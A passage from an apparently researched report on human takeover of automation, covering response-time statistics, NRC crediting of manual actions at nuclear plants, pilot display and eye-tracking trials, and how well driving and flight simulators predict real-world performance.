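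A team that times its own crews doesn't have to guess the median, but a small sample still leaves σ very uncertain. If five crews give a σ of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the true value runs from 0.30 to 1.44. Even if the median were known to be 4 seconds, the share of responses later than 10 seconds could be anywhere from 0.1 to 26 per cent. With 20 crews, the range would narrow to between 0.8 and 10 per cent. These intervals also assume that the curve has the right shape, which is hard to check for slow responses because a small trial contains so few of them.

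In HCR/ORE, the response time covers only the mental part of the task, so analysts first subtract the time the physical action takes from the time available. If the action takes 2 of the 10 seconds in the invented case, crews have 8 seconds left to decide. With σ at 0.5, the share of late responses rises from 3 to 8 per cent. The curve covers only slow responses, so analysts have to add the risk that a crew quickly settles on the wrong diagnosis.

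### People who never respond

Some participants have still not responded when a run ends. Their response times are unknown but must be longer than the run. Statisticians call such a result a *censored observation*.

In a hypothetical trial, ten drivers have 10 seconds to respond before the simulator stops. Eight respond after 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds, and two do not respond. Leaving out these two drivers greatly changes the fitted time-reliability curve.

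| Treatment of the two drivers | Median | σ | Predicted share later than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.0 s | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| Kept as "longer than 10 s" | 5.1 s | 0.61 | 13% |

Dropping the two drivers who had not responded when the run ended makes late responses look about one-seventeenth as common, although a fifth of the drivers in the trial were late. Recording those two drivers' response times as 10 seconds would also be wrong, because they had still not responded by then.

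To include censored observations in the fit, the analyst uses the probability of a response at the recorded time for each driver who responded, and the probability of a response time longer than 10 seconds for each driver who did not. Standard statistical software then finds the median and σ that make the whole set of results most probable.

This method assumes that everyone would have responded eventually. A driver who has fallen asleep may never respond, and no single curve describes a mixture of slow drivers and sleeping ones. If several people never respond, the team should report their share separately and fit the curve to the rest.

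The method also assumes that when a run ends early, the reason is unrelated to how the person was doing. A computer crash 6 seconds into a run usually meets this condition, so the analyst can record the response time as "longer than 6 seconds". An instructor who stops a run because the crew is struggling violates the assumption, since that crew would probably have taken longer than others still working at that point. It is better to let such runs continue to the planned end, or to count them as failures if the crew had no realistic chance of succeeding.

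### Twenty runs are not always twenty trials

The formula for the upper limit requires independent trials. Runs by one crew may not be independent, because they share the same people, habits and training. If five crews each fly four scenarios without a failure, treating the 20 runs as independent gives a limit of 14 per cent. But if each crew would either cope with all four scenarios or fail all four, the extra runs would add no information, and the correct limit would be the 45 per cent for five trials.

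Most cases lie between these extremes. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same crew. With four runs per crew and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 20 runs count as about eight independent runs, and the limit is 31 per cent.

When every run succeeds, the data contain no information about ρ, because there are no failures that could cluster within crews. The cautious choice is to use the number of crews, rather than the number of runs, as the sample size. Extra simulator time is usually better used to test more crews. Repeated runs still help identify which scenarios cause trouble and whether a crew is consistent.

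Crews' results can also be correlated. If one instructor taught all five crews the same mistaken idea about an alarm, they may all make the same error. Unusually good teaching at one plant can also make a design look safer than it would be elsewhere. No formula based only on that plant's results can correct for these effects.

### How the NRC credits a manual action

Nuclear regulators compare the time an action takes with the time available and require a margin between them. They rarely ask for a failure rate from such trials. The main US guidance is Chapter 18 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), whose Attachment A covers manual actions that a plant wants to rely on in its safety analysis. The chapter guides the agency's reviewers but is not a regulation, so a plant may propose another method if it can justify it.

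The attachment sets out four phases.

| Phase | What the applicant does | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | Calculates the time available from the plant's behaviour and estimates the time required from the sequence of actions | The time required fits within the time available, with an adequate margin |
| 2. Preliminary validation | Has a separate group check the estimate, for example with a walkthrough, mock-up or part-task simulator | The estimate is realistic and repeatable |
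| 3. Integrated system validation | Times crews in a simulator that matches the plant | The crews' mean time and each crew's time meet their limits |
| 4. Long-term monitoring | Tracks whether crews can still perform the action | Performance still supports the safety analysis |

In the first phase, the applicant may count only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. It must also assume the minimum staffing that the plant's rules allow, or show that extra people would arrive in time. Estimates for each step can come from interviews, past events, computer models or expert panels. The NRC warns that expert judgement can be biased, and that time intervals in the American Nuclear Society's standard for manual actions may be inaccurate because they were validated on analogue controls. The warning about the standard predates its 2019 edition.

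One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If the gap between the time available and the time required is small, for example less than 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the action more closely and expects at least two methods in the preliminary validation. This extra scrutiny is sensible because a five-minute error in an estimate matters far more when the gap is ten minutes than when it is two hours.

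The third phase has two time criteria. The crews' mean time must not exceed the analysis's estimate of the time required, and each crew's time plus a margin must be less than the time available. In a hypothetical example, crews at a plant have 20 minutes available for an action, the estimated time required is 12 minutes, and the margin is 5. Five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 minutes. The action passes because their mean is 11.2 minutes and the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 19. If the slowest crew had taken 16 minutes, the action would have failed because that crew's total would have been 21 minutes, even though the mean of 11.6 would still have met the first criterion.

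If we considered only that all five crews succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 45 per cent. Their completion times support a stronger conclusion, because all five finished well before the deadline. If the times follow the time-reliability curve, the chance that another crew would need more than 20 minutes is about 1.7 per cent, after allowing for the small sample. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and applies only to crews and conditions like those in the trial.

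At an operating plant, all the crews take part in the third phase, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the same crew would succeed on another day, in a different version of the event or after its members change. The attachment does not specify a target failure rate or a confidence level. When the NRC consulted on an earlier version in 2009, some commenters asked for more guidance on uncertainty in the time available and the time required.

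If crews fail in the simulator, the applicant has to change the design strategy, then analyse and validate it again. The NRC says the applicant should consider automation if no manual strategy works.

The detailed rules for the simulator trial come from NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, usually known by its number, NUREG-0711. It divides a design programme into 12 elements:

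1. Programme management
2. Review of operating experience
3. Analysis of functions and their allocation to people or automation
4. Task analysis
5. Staffing and qualifications
6. Treatment of important human actions
7. Interface design
8. Procedure development
9. Training development
10. Verification and validation
11. Design implementation
12. Monitoring of human performance

The crew trial belongs to the tenth element. Each crew should get a similar range of scenarios, in an order that varies between crews. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews. The applicant has to run a pilot study with people who will not take part in the real trial. It also has to decide which measures determine a pass and which only help to explain the results. The applicant should allow a margin of error when interpreting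 the results, because performance may vary slightly more in real operation than in the trial.

Both documents are still in use. The NRC interface guidelines published in January 2026 refer to the *Standard Review Plan* and the third revision of NUREG-0711, from 2012. That revision was written with large light-water reactors in mind, and the agency has prepared interim guidance for tailoring reviews to smaller and different designs.

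In the fourth phase, the NRC lets a plant combine monitoring with existing programmes, including the regular training of licensed operators, so it need not repeat the full trial. In the constructed plant, an instructor could time the 12-minute action whenever it came up in training. If crews that once took 11 minutes began to take 14, they would still meet the deadline, and the plant would have time to find out why they had slowed before any crew missed it.

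## Using the recordings to change interfaces and training

When crews fail in a trial or respond too late, the team can narrow down what to change by finding the point at which the takeover went wrong. The table applies this to the silent airspeed failure.

| What the recording contains | Probable weak point | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot never fixates on the airspeed | Placement or salience | Move the reading or make it stand out |
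| The pilot looks at the airspeed but blames a headwind | Content | Display the information that contradicts the reading |
| The pilot says the airspeed is false, then takes the wrong action | Controls, procedure or practice | Relabel a control, rewrite a step or rehearse the choice |
| The pilot does the right things in the right order, but too late | Workload or too little time | Remove a competing task, shorten the procedure or warn earlier |

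These links between failure and remedy are hypotheses, because the same recording can fit several causes. A pilot may miss the airspeed because the display is easy to overlook, or because a complicated radio call is taking all their attention. A brighter display might help in the first case but only interrupt the call in the second. A pilot who blames a headwind may need a better display, or may need training because they never learned how blocked pitot tubes behave.

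A second trial therefore has to test the change, and it may also reveal a problem that the first could not. If a pilot never looked at the airspeed, the first trial can't show whether they would have understood it, so a team that fixes the placement may then find that the content is confusing too. Chance is another reason to retest. The display that did worst in a small trial probably did so partly because of bad luck, so a team that redesigns it should expect better results next time even if the redesign does nothing.

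### A constructed comparison of three displays

In this invented example, 20 airline pilots each face the silent airspeed failure once, during a climb in a full flight simulator. The blocked tubes make the indicated speed rise as the aircraft climbs, which tempts pilots to raise the nose and so reduce the actual speed. The team decides beforehand that a safe recovery means setting a safe pitch and thrust within 30 seconds, then keeping the actual speed within the aircraft's limits for two minutes.

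Nine pilots recovered safely. Of the other 11, two never looked at the airspeed reading, seven looked and believed it, one realised it was false but followed the wrong checklist, and one did everything right but took 41 seconds.

Seven people believed the reading, which suggests that the main problem is the display's content. The team writes software that calculates the speed the current pitch and thrust would normally produce and marks it next to the indicated speed. It also builds a simpler version, in which the same software makes the border of the airspeed scale flash when the two speeds disagree. If the problem is content, the marker should help much more than the flashing border.

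For the retest, the team recruits 60 new pilots and randomly assigns 20 to the old display and 20 to each of the two new ones. The team tests the old display again because the new pilots might be better than those in the baseline test. All three groups get the same amount of training on unreliable airspeed, so extra practice cannot explain a difference.

The failure is also different this time. The tubes block during a descent, so the indicated speed falls and pilots are tempted to lower the nose when they shouldn't. A pilot who had heard about the first trial and memorised "push the nose down" would make things worse.

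| Result, out of 20 pilots | Old display | Flashing border | Expected-speed marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the airspeed within 5 seconds | 12 | 19 | 14 |
| Said that the airspeed was false | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Recovered safely | 10 | 11 | 17 |

The designs are compared on safe recovery, and the marker is better by that measure. The flashing border attracted almost every pilot's gaze, but only one more pilot recovered with it than with the old display. A team that judged the designs by time to first fixation would have chosen the border.

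The marker raised the recovery rate by 35 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 57. It probably helps, but the trial is too small to tell by how much. The team would also need to test flights in which the indicated speed is right and the expected speed is wrong, perhaps because ice has added drag. In those flights, the marker could lead a pilot to distrust a good instrument.

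### The SafeTEAM landing assistant

The European project SafeTEAM tested a real prototype in a similar way, though with far fewer pilots. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that predicts whether a landing approach will be *unstable*, for example because the aircraft will still be too fast 1,000 feet above the airfield. Pilots are supposed to abandon such an approach and go around. The assistant made its prediction four nautical miles from the runway. If it predicted an unstable approach, it showed the word STABILIZE in yellow on the primary flight display.

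The document contains both the results and the plan, which the team finished before the experiments, so readers can compare them. Under the plan, five pilots would each fly six approaches to Munich, three with the assistant and three without, for a total of 30. The results cover 24. The analyses of workload and awareness use four pilots, and the average usability score comes from three. The session timetable also lists questionnaires on trust and acceptability, but the results include no scores for either.

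According to the plan, the trial was too small to test directly whether the assistant prevents unstable approaches or makes pilots more willing to go around, so it would study awareness, workload and usability instead. Yet in their abstract, Beller and colleagues claim a safety benefit, "especially regarding go-around compliance". Pilots went around in only one of the eight unstable approaches, and that pilot said the decision was already forming when the assistant reinforced it. Beller and colleagues concede in their discussion that a quantitative analysis of go-arounds was not feasible, so the claim rests on that comment and the interviews.

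The prediction software also performed poorly in the trial, catching only one of the eight unstable approaches and wrongly flagging one of the 16 stable ones. In its original tests on airline data, it had caught 53 per cent of unstable approaches. When engineers made the simulated aircraft follow the paths of 88 unstable airline approaches, it caught 21 (24 per cent). They then adjusted the software to suit the simulated aircraft before the trial, but it did no better.

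Pilots rated their awareness of the situation higher with the assistant on (9.56 on a scale from 1 to 11) than with it off (8.19), a statistically significant difference. Beller and colleagues suggest that even a crude cue may draw attention to a developing problem. But pilots saw at most two alerts, so the ratings mostly describe approaches in which the assistant displayed nothing. Pilots may have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that all was well, which would be worrying because the software missed many unstable approaches.

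The most useful findings are that pilots thought the alert came too late, at four miles, and that its message was too vague. One estimated that it would take three extra seconds to work out whether the word referred to speed, glide path or something else. At 150 knots, the speed controllers assigned in some of the scenarios, an aircraft covers the mile or so between the alert and the 1,000-foot check in about 24 seconds. An alert at six miles, which one pilot proposed, would give the crew over a minute before the check.

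The team had drawn on earlier research with users for the four-mile design and had rejected naming the faulty parameter. Trying the assistant in a simulator evidently brought out objections that the earlier discussions had not settled. Another trial would be needed to test whether an earlier and more specific alert leads to safer landings.

### Measuring which skills have faded

If the problem is the pilot's skill rather than the display, the airline needs to know which skill to train. Honeywell studied this for the FAA by comparing pilots who were still flying with pilots who had stopped. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's first step, an inventory of what managing a flight path requires. The inventory starts with objectives, breaks each one into mental tasks, and lists the knowledge and skills each task needs. An instructor who sees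 a pilot enter a holding pattern incorrectly could use such a list to work out what the pilot did not know or failed to do.

The researchers then had 24 pilots fly seven scenarios in Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 simulators. Eight had flown recently, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the flight management and autoflight systems work and interact seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Skill at collecting information, integrating it and estimating quantities seemed to decline more than skill at predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest used the first three skills slightly less often.

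These results can reasonably guide what a refresher course emphasises, but the groups were small and contained different people, so some of the differences may have existed before anyone stopped flying. Lubold and colleagues also found signs that time away was not the only cause. They suggest continual reinforcement and training in self-assessment as possible remedies. The study measured what pilots had lost, so it can't show whether either remedy works.

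A gaze recording could miss such a loss. Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2015 on an experiment led by Casner, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised, but other skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An airline that checked only instrument scanning would not have seen that these skills needed retraining.

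### NASA's monitoring study

NASA researchers tried training pilots to think about what they needed to know, without telling them where to look. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, describes a trial with 19 first officers in a Boeing 737-700 full flight simulator. Each acted as pilot monitoring in four scenarios, with 15 monitoring challenges in all. The captain was working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes.

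After flying two scenarios, each first officer had an hour of training in *sensemaking*, which treats monitoring as a cycle in which pilots form a picture of the aircraft's situation, ask what they still need to know, and look for the answer. The first officers then flew the other two scenarios, which presented similar challenges. An initial analysis found no difference in their gaze before and after the training.

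That does not mean the training failed, because it was not meant to change where pilots looked. The paper also provides no evidence that the training worked, because it does not compare how many challenges pilots handled before and after. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the pilots took both halves of the test on the same day and there was no untrained group. Practice in the first two scenarios might have been enough to improve the later results.

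Comparing successful and unsuccessful pilots was more informative. Zaal and colleagues analysed four challenges, using the 17 pilots with usable gaze data. In one, air traffic control assigned a speed that made it almost impossible to descend to the required altitude in time. Pilots who noticed the problem looked mostly at the navigation display, which can show the vertical path. In two others, the pilot had to extend the flaps at a suitable speed, and successful pilots looked mostly at the primary flight display, which shows the airspeed. Where the unsuccessful pilots looked seemed to vary less from one challenge to another.

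Zaal and colleagues conclude that part of the skill is looking for the information each problem requires, and they question how far anyone can identify and train fixed scan patterns. This fits the results, but the evidence is thin because few pilots failed some of the challenges and the researchers did no statistical tests comparing successful and unsuccessful pilots. In one challenge, the captain asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, above its 170-knot limit. Unsuccessful pilots moved the lever almost immediately, so their percentages cover only a very short period of looking.

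The flap challenge also shows why choosing a remedy can be hard. A first officer who moved the lever might not have checked the speed, or might have known it was too high but hesitated to contradict the captain. A clearer speed limit on the display would help only an officer who hadn't checked, while one who hesitated would need practice in speaking up.

The study also tested turning off the flight director, which the airline's instructors had reason to favour because they believed its guidance kept the monitoring pilot's eyes on the primary flight display. There was no sign that this would free pilots to look elsewhere. They spent 41 per cent of the final approach looking at that display with the flight director on and 49 per cent with it off, a difference just short of statistical significance.

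### Showing instructors where the pilot looks

During simulator training, instructors usually sit behind the pilots and see mostly their backs. The position paper *Towards eye tracking as a support tool for pilot training and assessment* (Niehorster, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2020) argues that gaze data could help instructors distinguish a pilot who missed a reading from one who looked at it but did not act.

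Niehorster and colleagues doubt that a live or replayed gaze marker is the right way to provide this help. People move their eyes at least three times a second, so the last 90 seconds of a landing would contain about 270 fixations. No instructor can count those while running the simulator and playing the part of air traffic control. They propose dashboards that summarise the data, such as a map of how long ago each pilot last looked at each instrument. They also want the dashboard to display the tracker's uncertainty, so an instructor doesn't criticise a pilot for a calibration error.

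The Royal Australian Air Force tried the live version. *Augmenting pilot training through an unobtrusive eye-tracking system* (Wilson, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with instructors teaching in a jet-trainer simulator. Most of the researchers worked for Seeing Machines, which makes the tracker. In the first experiment, instructors rated training sessions on scales from 0 to 100.

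| Average rating | No gaze display, 25 sessions | Gaze display, first course, 4 sessions | Gaze display, second course, 19 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the trainee's scanning | 36.2 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Ability to interpret the scanning | 29.8 | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Instructor's workload | 33.6 | 38.2 | 62.4 |

The evidence of improvement in the first course comes from four sessions with two instructors. In the second course, awareness was no better with the display than without it, and workload was almost twice as high. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate tracking and to night flights, when the tracker's infrared light was incompatible with the pilots' night-vision equipment. They conclude that instructors benefit when the system works properly. Four sessions are weak evidence for that, and a training school might also face the problems seen in the second course.

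In the second experiment, five instructors watched recorded manoeuvres and judged whether the pilot was a trainee or an instructor. They were right 90.0 per cent of the time without the gaze display and 70.7 per cent with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only five instructors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The instructors watched over an internet connection that made the video stutter, and most had little experience with gaze displays. One said the jumping marker was distracting. Several thought the tool would be more useful for beginners or struggling trainees, because the advanced trainees in the study already scanned well.

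Neither experiment tested whether trainees learned more. An instructor might feel better informed and still give the same advice, or give worse advice after misreading the marker. To find out, a training school would have to randomly assign trainees to instruction with or without gaze feedback and compare how well they handled a later failure.

### Teaching to the measure

The main objection to using recordings in training is that trainees may learn to produce whatever the instructor measures. Suppose an airline finds long gaps between looks at the airspeed and tells pilots to check it at least every 10 seconds. Pilots can follow this rule by moving their eyes on schedule while thinking about something else. The next recordings will look better, but the pilots may be no more likely to notice a false reading. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing would have passed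 a test of where they looked.

Trainees can also memorise a response that works only in the scenario they practised. Casner and colleagues suspected this of the pilots who did worse when familiar failures came unexpectedly. Airlines have an incentive to tolerate it because pass rates rise, and instructors may not notice because the trainees perform well in the practised scenario.

Measuring whether pilots recover safely is the best way to guard against their simply rehearsing where to look. Gaze can explain why someone failed, but it should not be the target. Niehorster and colleagues suggest that an instructor who sees on the dashboard that a pilot is neglecting an instrument could trigger an unexpected event that only that instrument reveals. A pilot who is looking without thinking would probably miss the event, while one who had a good reason to look elsewhere might still catch it in time.

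Trainees can memorise a recovery too, so measuring outcomes doesn't prevent memorisation. The retest therefore needs to change the failure itself, not just the airport or the weather. At least one version should call for a different response, as in the constructed airspeed trial. Including a similar-looking event in which the right response is to leave the automation on also helps, because otherwise a trainee who disconnects it at the first sign of trouble will appear to have good judgement. For a longitudinal part of their study, Lubold and colleagues changed the flight papers, charts and some of the air traffic control instructions so that pilots could not rely on remembering them.

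Delaying the retest shows whether the training lasts. If pilots fly the test an hour after the lesson, they may do well because they still remember the instructor's examples. A gap of several months is closer to what they will face in service, but some participants will drop out, and those who return may be the most motivated. An untrained group must wait just as long and fly the same retest so that the airline can separate the effect of the course from the effect of months of ordinary flying.

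The studies in this section do not establish that their training methods or tools transfer to new failures. NASA retested its pilots within hours on similar challenges, the Australian experiments measured instructors' opinions and judgements, and SafeTEAM had no later retest. The Honeywell study examined skill loss but did not test a course to restore those skills.

An airline could collect some of the missing evidence during recurrent training by randomly choosing half its pilots for sensemaking training or gaze feedback and giving the others the same number of simulator hours. At their next session six months later, all the pilots would face an unfamiliar failure. Scorers who did not know who had received the new training would judge whether each pilot recovered safely.

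## How far simulator results hold in real operation

Even a retest months after training takes place in a simulator, but the airline wants to know what its pilots will do in an aircraft. A simulator has *absolute validity* for a measure if it gives the same number as real operation, such as the same median takeover time. It has *relative validity* if a change, such as a new alert, affects the measure in the same direction in both places, even if the size of the effect differs. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, apply this older distinction to driving automation. They also distinguish how closely the cab and controls match a real vehicle from how closely people's behaviour matches their behaviour on the road, and argue that behaviour matters more.

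Relative validity is enough for choosing between designs. In a constructed example, drivers take an average of 3.2 seconds with one alert and 4.0 with another in the simulator, but 4.0 and 5.0 seconds on the road. A team relying on the simulator would still pick the faster alert. But if the deadline is 4.5 seconds, the average driver using the slower alert would have half a second to spare in the simulator and be half a second late on the road. Any decision that compares people's performance with a fixed limit therefore needs absolute validity. Examples are setting a car's time budget, claiming that 85 per cent of drivers can control a fault, and crediting a manual action at a nuclear plant.

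### Takeovers on the road and on a test track

Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 drivers in a fixed-base simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways using Autopilot, with a safety driver beside them. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers received a voice prompt and a message with either a request to take control or a notice that automation was available. None of these prompts was urgent, and the researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

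| Median time from the prompt | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Driver resumes control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Driver hands control to the automation | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Eriksson and colleagues found that drivers took 48 per cent longer to resume control in the simulator than in the Tesla, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. The slowest response took 25.75 seconds in the simulator and 15.41 seconds in the Tesla. Part of the gap has other causes, because the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen in the centre console, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. Unlike the simulator drivers, the Tesla drivers also had experience with driver assistance systems. Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the driving environment because two earlier studies found differences of similar size. That is possible, but those studies can't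 show how much time this touch screen added.

The claim of strong relative validity rests on a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the two settings. But no driver took part in both, so the researchers matched the groups for age, gender and experience, sorted each group's times from shortest to longest, and correlated the two lists. Sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. For example, takeover times of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 seconds have a correlation above 0.99 with invented shoelace-tying times of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 70 seconds. The reported correlation shows that both sets of takeover times have a similar shape, with a long tail of slow responses, but not whether the simulator would rank two alerts correctly.

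In the simulator, the table shows that resuming control took longer than handing it over, but on the road it took a tenth of a second less, so the simulator did not reproduce the road ranking. The road difference is small, though, and the controls differed, so this is weak evidence against relative validity too.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the same thing in a simulator and on real roads. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, reviews a real-road experiment in which a hidden human driver played the part of the automation. Drivers reading a magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch the automation off, compared with 3.5 seconds for drivers playing a game on a mounted tablet. In a simulator study in the same review, reading a magazine raised the median takeover time from 4.6 seconds with no task to 6.1. The difference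 was 1.5 seconds in both studies, but the exact match is probably luck because the comparison tasks differed and one study reported means and the other medians. Still, a team using a simulator to decide whether drivers should hold objects would have reached the right conclusion.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested 17 Volvo employees on a track, again with a hidden driver. The employees played a game while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. After a takeover request, they had to hold down two steering wheel buttons for 0.6 seconds, then steer through a narrow path between cones. On average, they took 2.91 seconds to switch the automation off after 4.5 minutes of automated driving, and 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes.

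The average of the two, 3.22 seconds, is close to the 3.20 seconds that the analysis of 129 mostly simulator-based studies predicts for a 10-second time budget. This agreement is encouraging for absolute validity, but it depends on the choice of equation, since one from another earlier publication predicts 3.75 seconds. It also depends on counting the 0.6 seconds of holding the buttons, a step many other cars would not require.

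In the simulator studies that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, people steered later after automation than after driving by hand. On the track they steered slightly earlier, and nobody crashed. The realism of the track may have helped, but so may the timing of the request to take over. It came 5 to 7 seconds before the car in front moved aside and revealed the cones, whereas in the simulator studies the request and the hazard appeared together. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Practice may also have helped, because every driver did the manual run before the two automated runs and so knew the cones better by then.

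For safety reasons, these road and track comparisons mostly involve calm or well-signalled takeovers. *The real T(h)OR* (2019) describes how researchers can create conditions closer to an emergency by using a driving robot on a closed track.

### What a simulator leaves out or changes

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers respond faster on the road partly because they sense more risk there than in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. The earlier studies they cite also found faster responses on the road, for tasks such as using in-car controls. Simulators therefore probably overestimate how long people take to respond to a non-urgent request to take over. This evidence doesn't cover emergencies, in which fear might speed people up or make them choose badly.

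A trial with only a few minutes of automation, by contrast, probably makes people look somewhat faster than they would be after an uneventful hour. Pipkorn and colleagues estimate that an extra 9.5 minutes of automation added 0.52 seconds to takeover time. Two studies they cite found increases of 0.1 seconds for 15 extra minutes and 0.5 seconds for 50. The increase may come from trouble with the controls rather than a loss of alertness. After the longer stretch on the track, four of the 17 drivers clicked the buttons instead of holding them and had to try again. Excluding those four lowers the mean from 3.53 to 3.12 seconds. Regular users would presumably learn to hold the buttons, but someone who rarely uses the system might not.

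The two biases may not cancel, because one comes from calm requests and the other from long waits, and a real takeover may involve either, both or neither.

Ordinary distraction is also more varied than the tasks researchers choose. In the on-road experiment with the magazine, drivers who had to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds to resume control, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for drivers who stayed facing forward with their hands free. A trial that offers only a mounted tablet will underestimate takeover times for people who turn round. Jarosch and colleagues add that people may be reluctant to interrupt what they are doing. A driver may want to finish a message to a manager much more than a participant wants to finish an experimenter's puzzle. The studies in the review conflict on purely mental tasks, some of which may keep people alert.

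Most driving simulators also lack the forces drivers feel when they steer and brake. This probably affects how well they handle the car after taking over more than how soon they press a button, but none of these comparisons establishes whether missing motion makes takeovers look better or worse. Simulators can also make people feel sick, and *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies* (2018) includes sickness among the problems researchers must plan for. If sick participants drop out, the remaining sample may differ from ordinary drivers in ways nobody has measured.

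The effect of being observed is the hardest to detect in road trials, because drivers are observed there too. The Tesla drivers had a safety driver beside them and an experimenter behind them, and the Volvo employees drove for their own employer. People may well be more attentive when watched, but comparing simulator drivers with road-trial drivers cannot measure this effect, because both groups are watched.

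### A week of monitoring before the simulator

Fatigue and stress vary from day to day, but most participants visit a simulator only once. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) tried to record some of that variation before a simulator session at Villanova University. The 38 participants faced the same hazards and tasks as in the Villanova experiment on body signals described earlier. For the seven days before the session, participants in the full study wore a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. Four times a day, a phone app asked about stress, mood and workload, and the morning survey also asked how well they had slept.

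The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from lasting differences between people. For heart rhythm during sleep, the share was 82 per cent, so a few nights would give a fair picture of someone's usual level. The share was 39 per cent for stress and only 15 per cent for sleep quality. Most of the variation in sleep ratings therefore came from differences between nights for the same person, or from noise in the ratings. A questionnaire about how someone usually sleeps would be a poor guide to how they slept the night before a takeover.

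If a bad night's sleep slows takeovers, a trial with one visit per driver will mix results from tired and rested people, and researchers won't be able to separate them. Few very tired people may take part, since they can cancel the appointment but still have to drive home from work. Hakiminejad and colleagues did not test whether the week's measurements predicted anything about driving. They present the study as a pilot, and it involved no takeovers on real roads. The hazards also came in the same fixed order as in the earlier experiment. The researchers write that conversation generally delayed drivers' first input, but the difference between conversation and no task was not statistically significant for either hazard.

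Participants had difficulty keeping up the records even for a week. They supplied 814 stress ratings, about 79 per cent of the maximum for 37 people, but only 157 sleep ratings, or about 61 per cent. If people skip the survey after their worst nights, the most important answers will be missing. A follow-up could test each driver on both good and bad days, though only the first takeover would be a surprise.

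### Responses measured on real flights

Airliners already record what pilots do with the controls, so simulator results can be checked directly against real flights. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, which runs the FAA's federal research centre. Researchers started with data from 30 million flights over five years and selected about 16,000 records involving stalls or aircraft that came too close together. They used onboard recorder data to measure how long crews took to complete the recovery procedure and each of its steps, such as lowering the nose or adding power. They also checked whether crews followed the prescribed order and how much time was available to avoid an accident. They used these measurements to estimate the probability that a crew would make an error or run out of time.

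These records are a better comparison for simulator results than an accident file because they include crews who recovered and landed normally. A manufacturer could restage the same kind of stall in a simulator and compare the times step by step. McCollum's article supports this method, but it gives no times or error rates, so it can't be used to judge how accurate simulators are.

The recorders hold control inputs and alerts, but not what the crew looked at or believed. The best interventions can also be the hardest to find, because researchers selected flights by the event and these interventions prevent it. A crew that noticed falling speed early and added thrust before the stall would not appear in the database.

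### What investigation reports leave out

In a 2025 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago analysed final investigation reports from around the world, published from 2000 to 2024. How often crews responded appropriately depended on which system had failed. The proportion was particularly low for instruments and navigation, fuel, and autoflight (the autopilot and related systems). Crews responded appropriately to electrical and hydraulic failures more often when the aircraft's alerting system gave a message, but messages made no substantial difference for the other three categories.

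This fits the simulator evidence from the Shanghai experiment, where test pilots and airline pilots also differed in their responses to false airspeed readings, but not to failures that triggered an alert. Crews responded better to electrical and hydraulic failures than in an earlier study of 1990 to 2000, but the rates for instruments and autoflight were low in both periods.

The percentages in a study of investigators' reports are not rates for ordinary flights, because investigators are more likely to write a report when something ends badly. In a hypothetical example, crews handle 950 of 1,000 instrument failures well, and investigators report on 19 of those and on 30 of the 50 handled badly. Crews handle 95 per cent of all the failures well, but only 39 per cent of those reported.

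The ranking of systems can be wrong too. Suppose crews also handle 950 of 1,000 hydraulic failures well, but these failures often damage the aircraft on landing even when the crew does everything right. Investigators therefore report on 95 of the well-handled failures and 30 of the other 50. The reports show 76 per cent appropriate responses for hydraulics, against 39 per cent for instruments, although crews were equally good at both. Agreement with simulator studies makes Perez Gago's ranking more credible, but the reports alone cannot rule out that it results from uneven reporting.

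*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a US Department of Transportation report, combines records of more serious events with voluntary reports, which add less serious ones. But pilots choose what to submit voluntarily, so the combined data still don't give a count of all failures.

### Simulated and real events at nuclear plants

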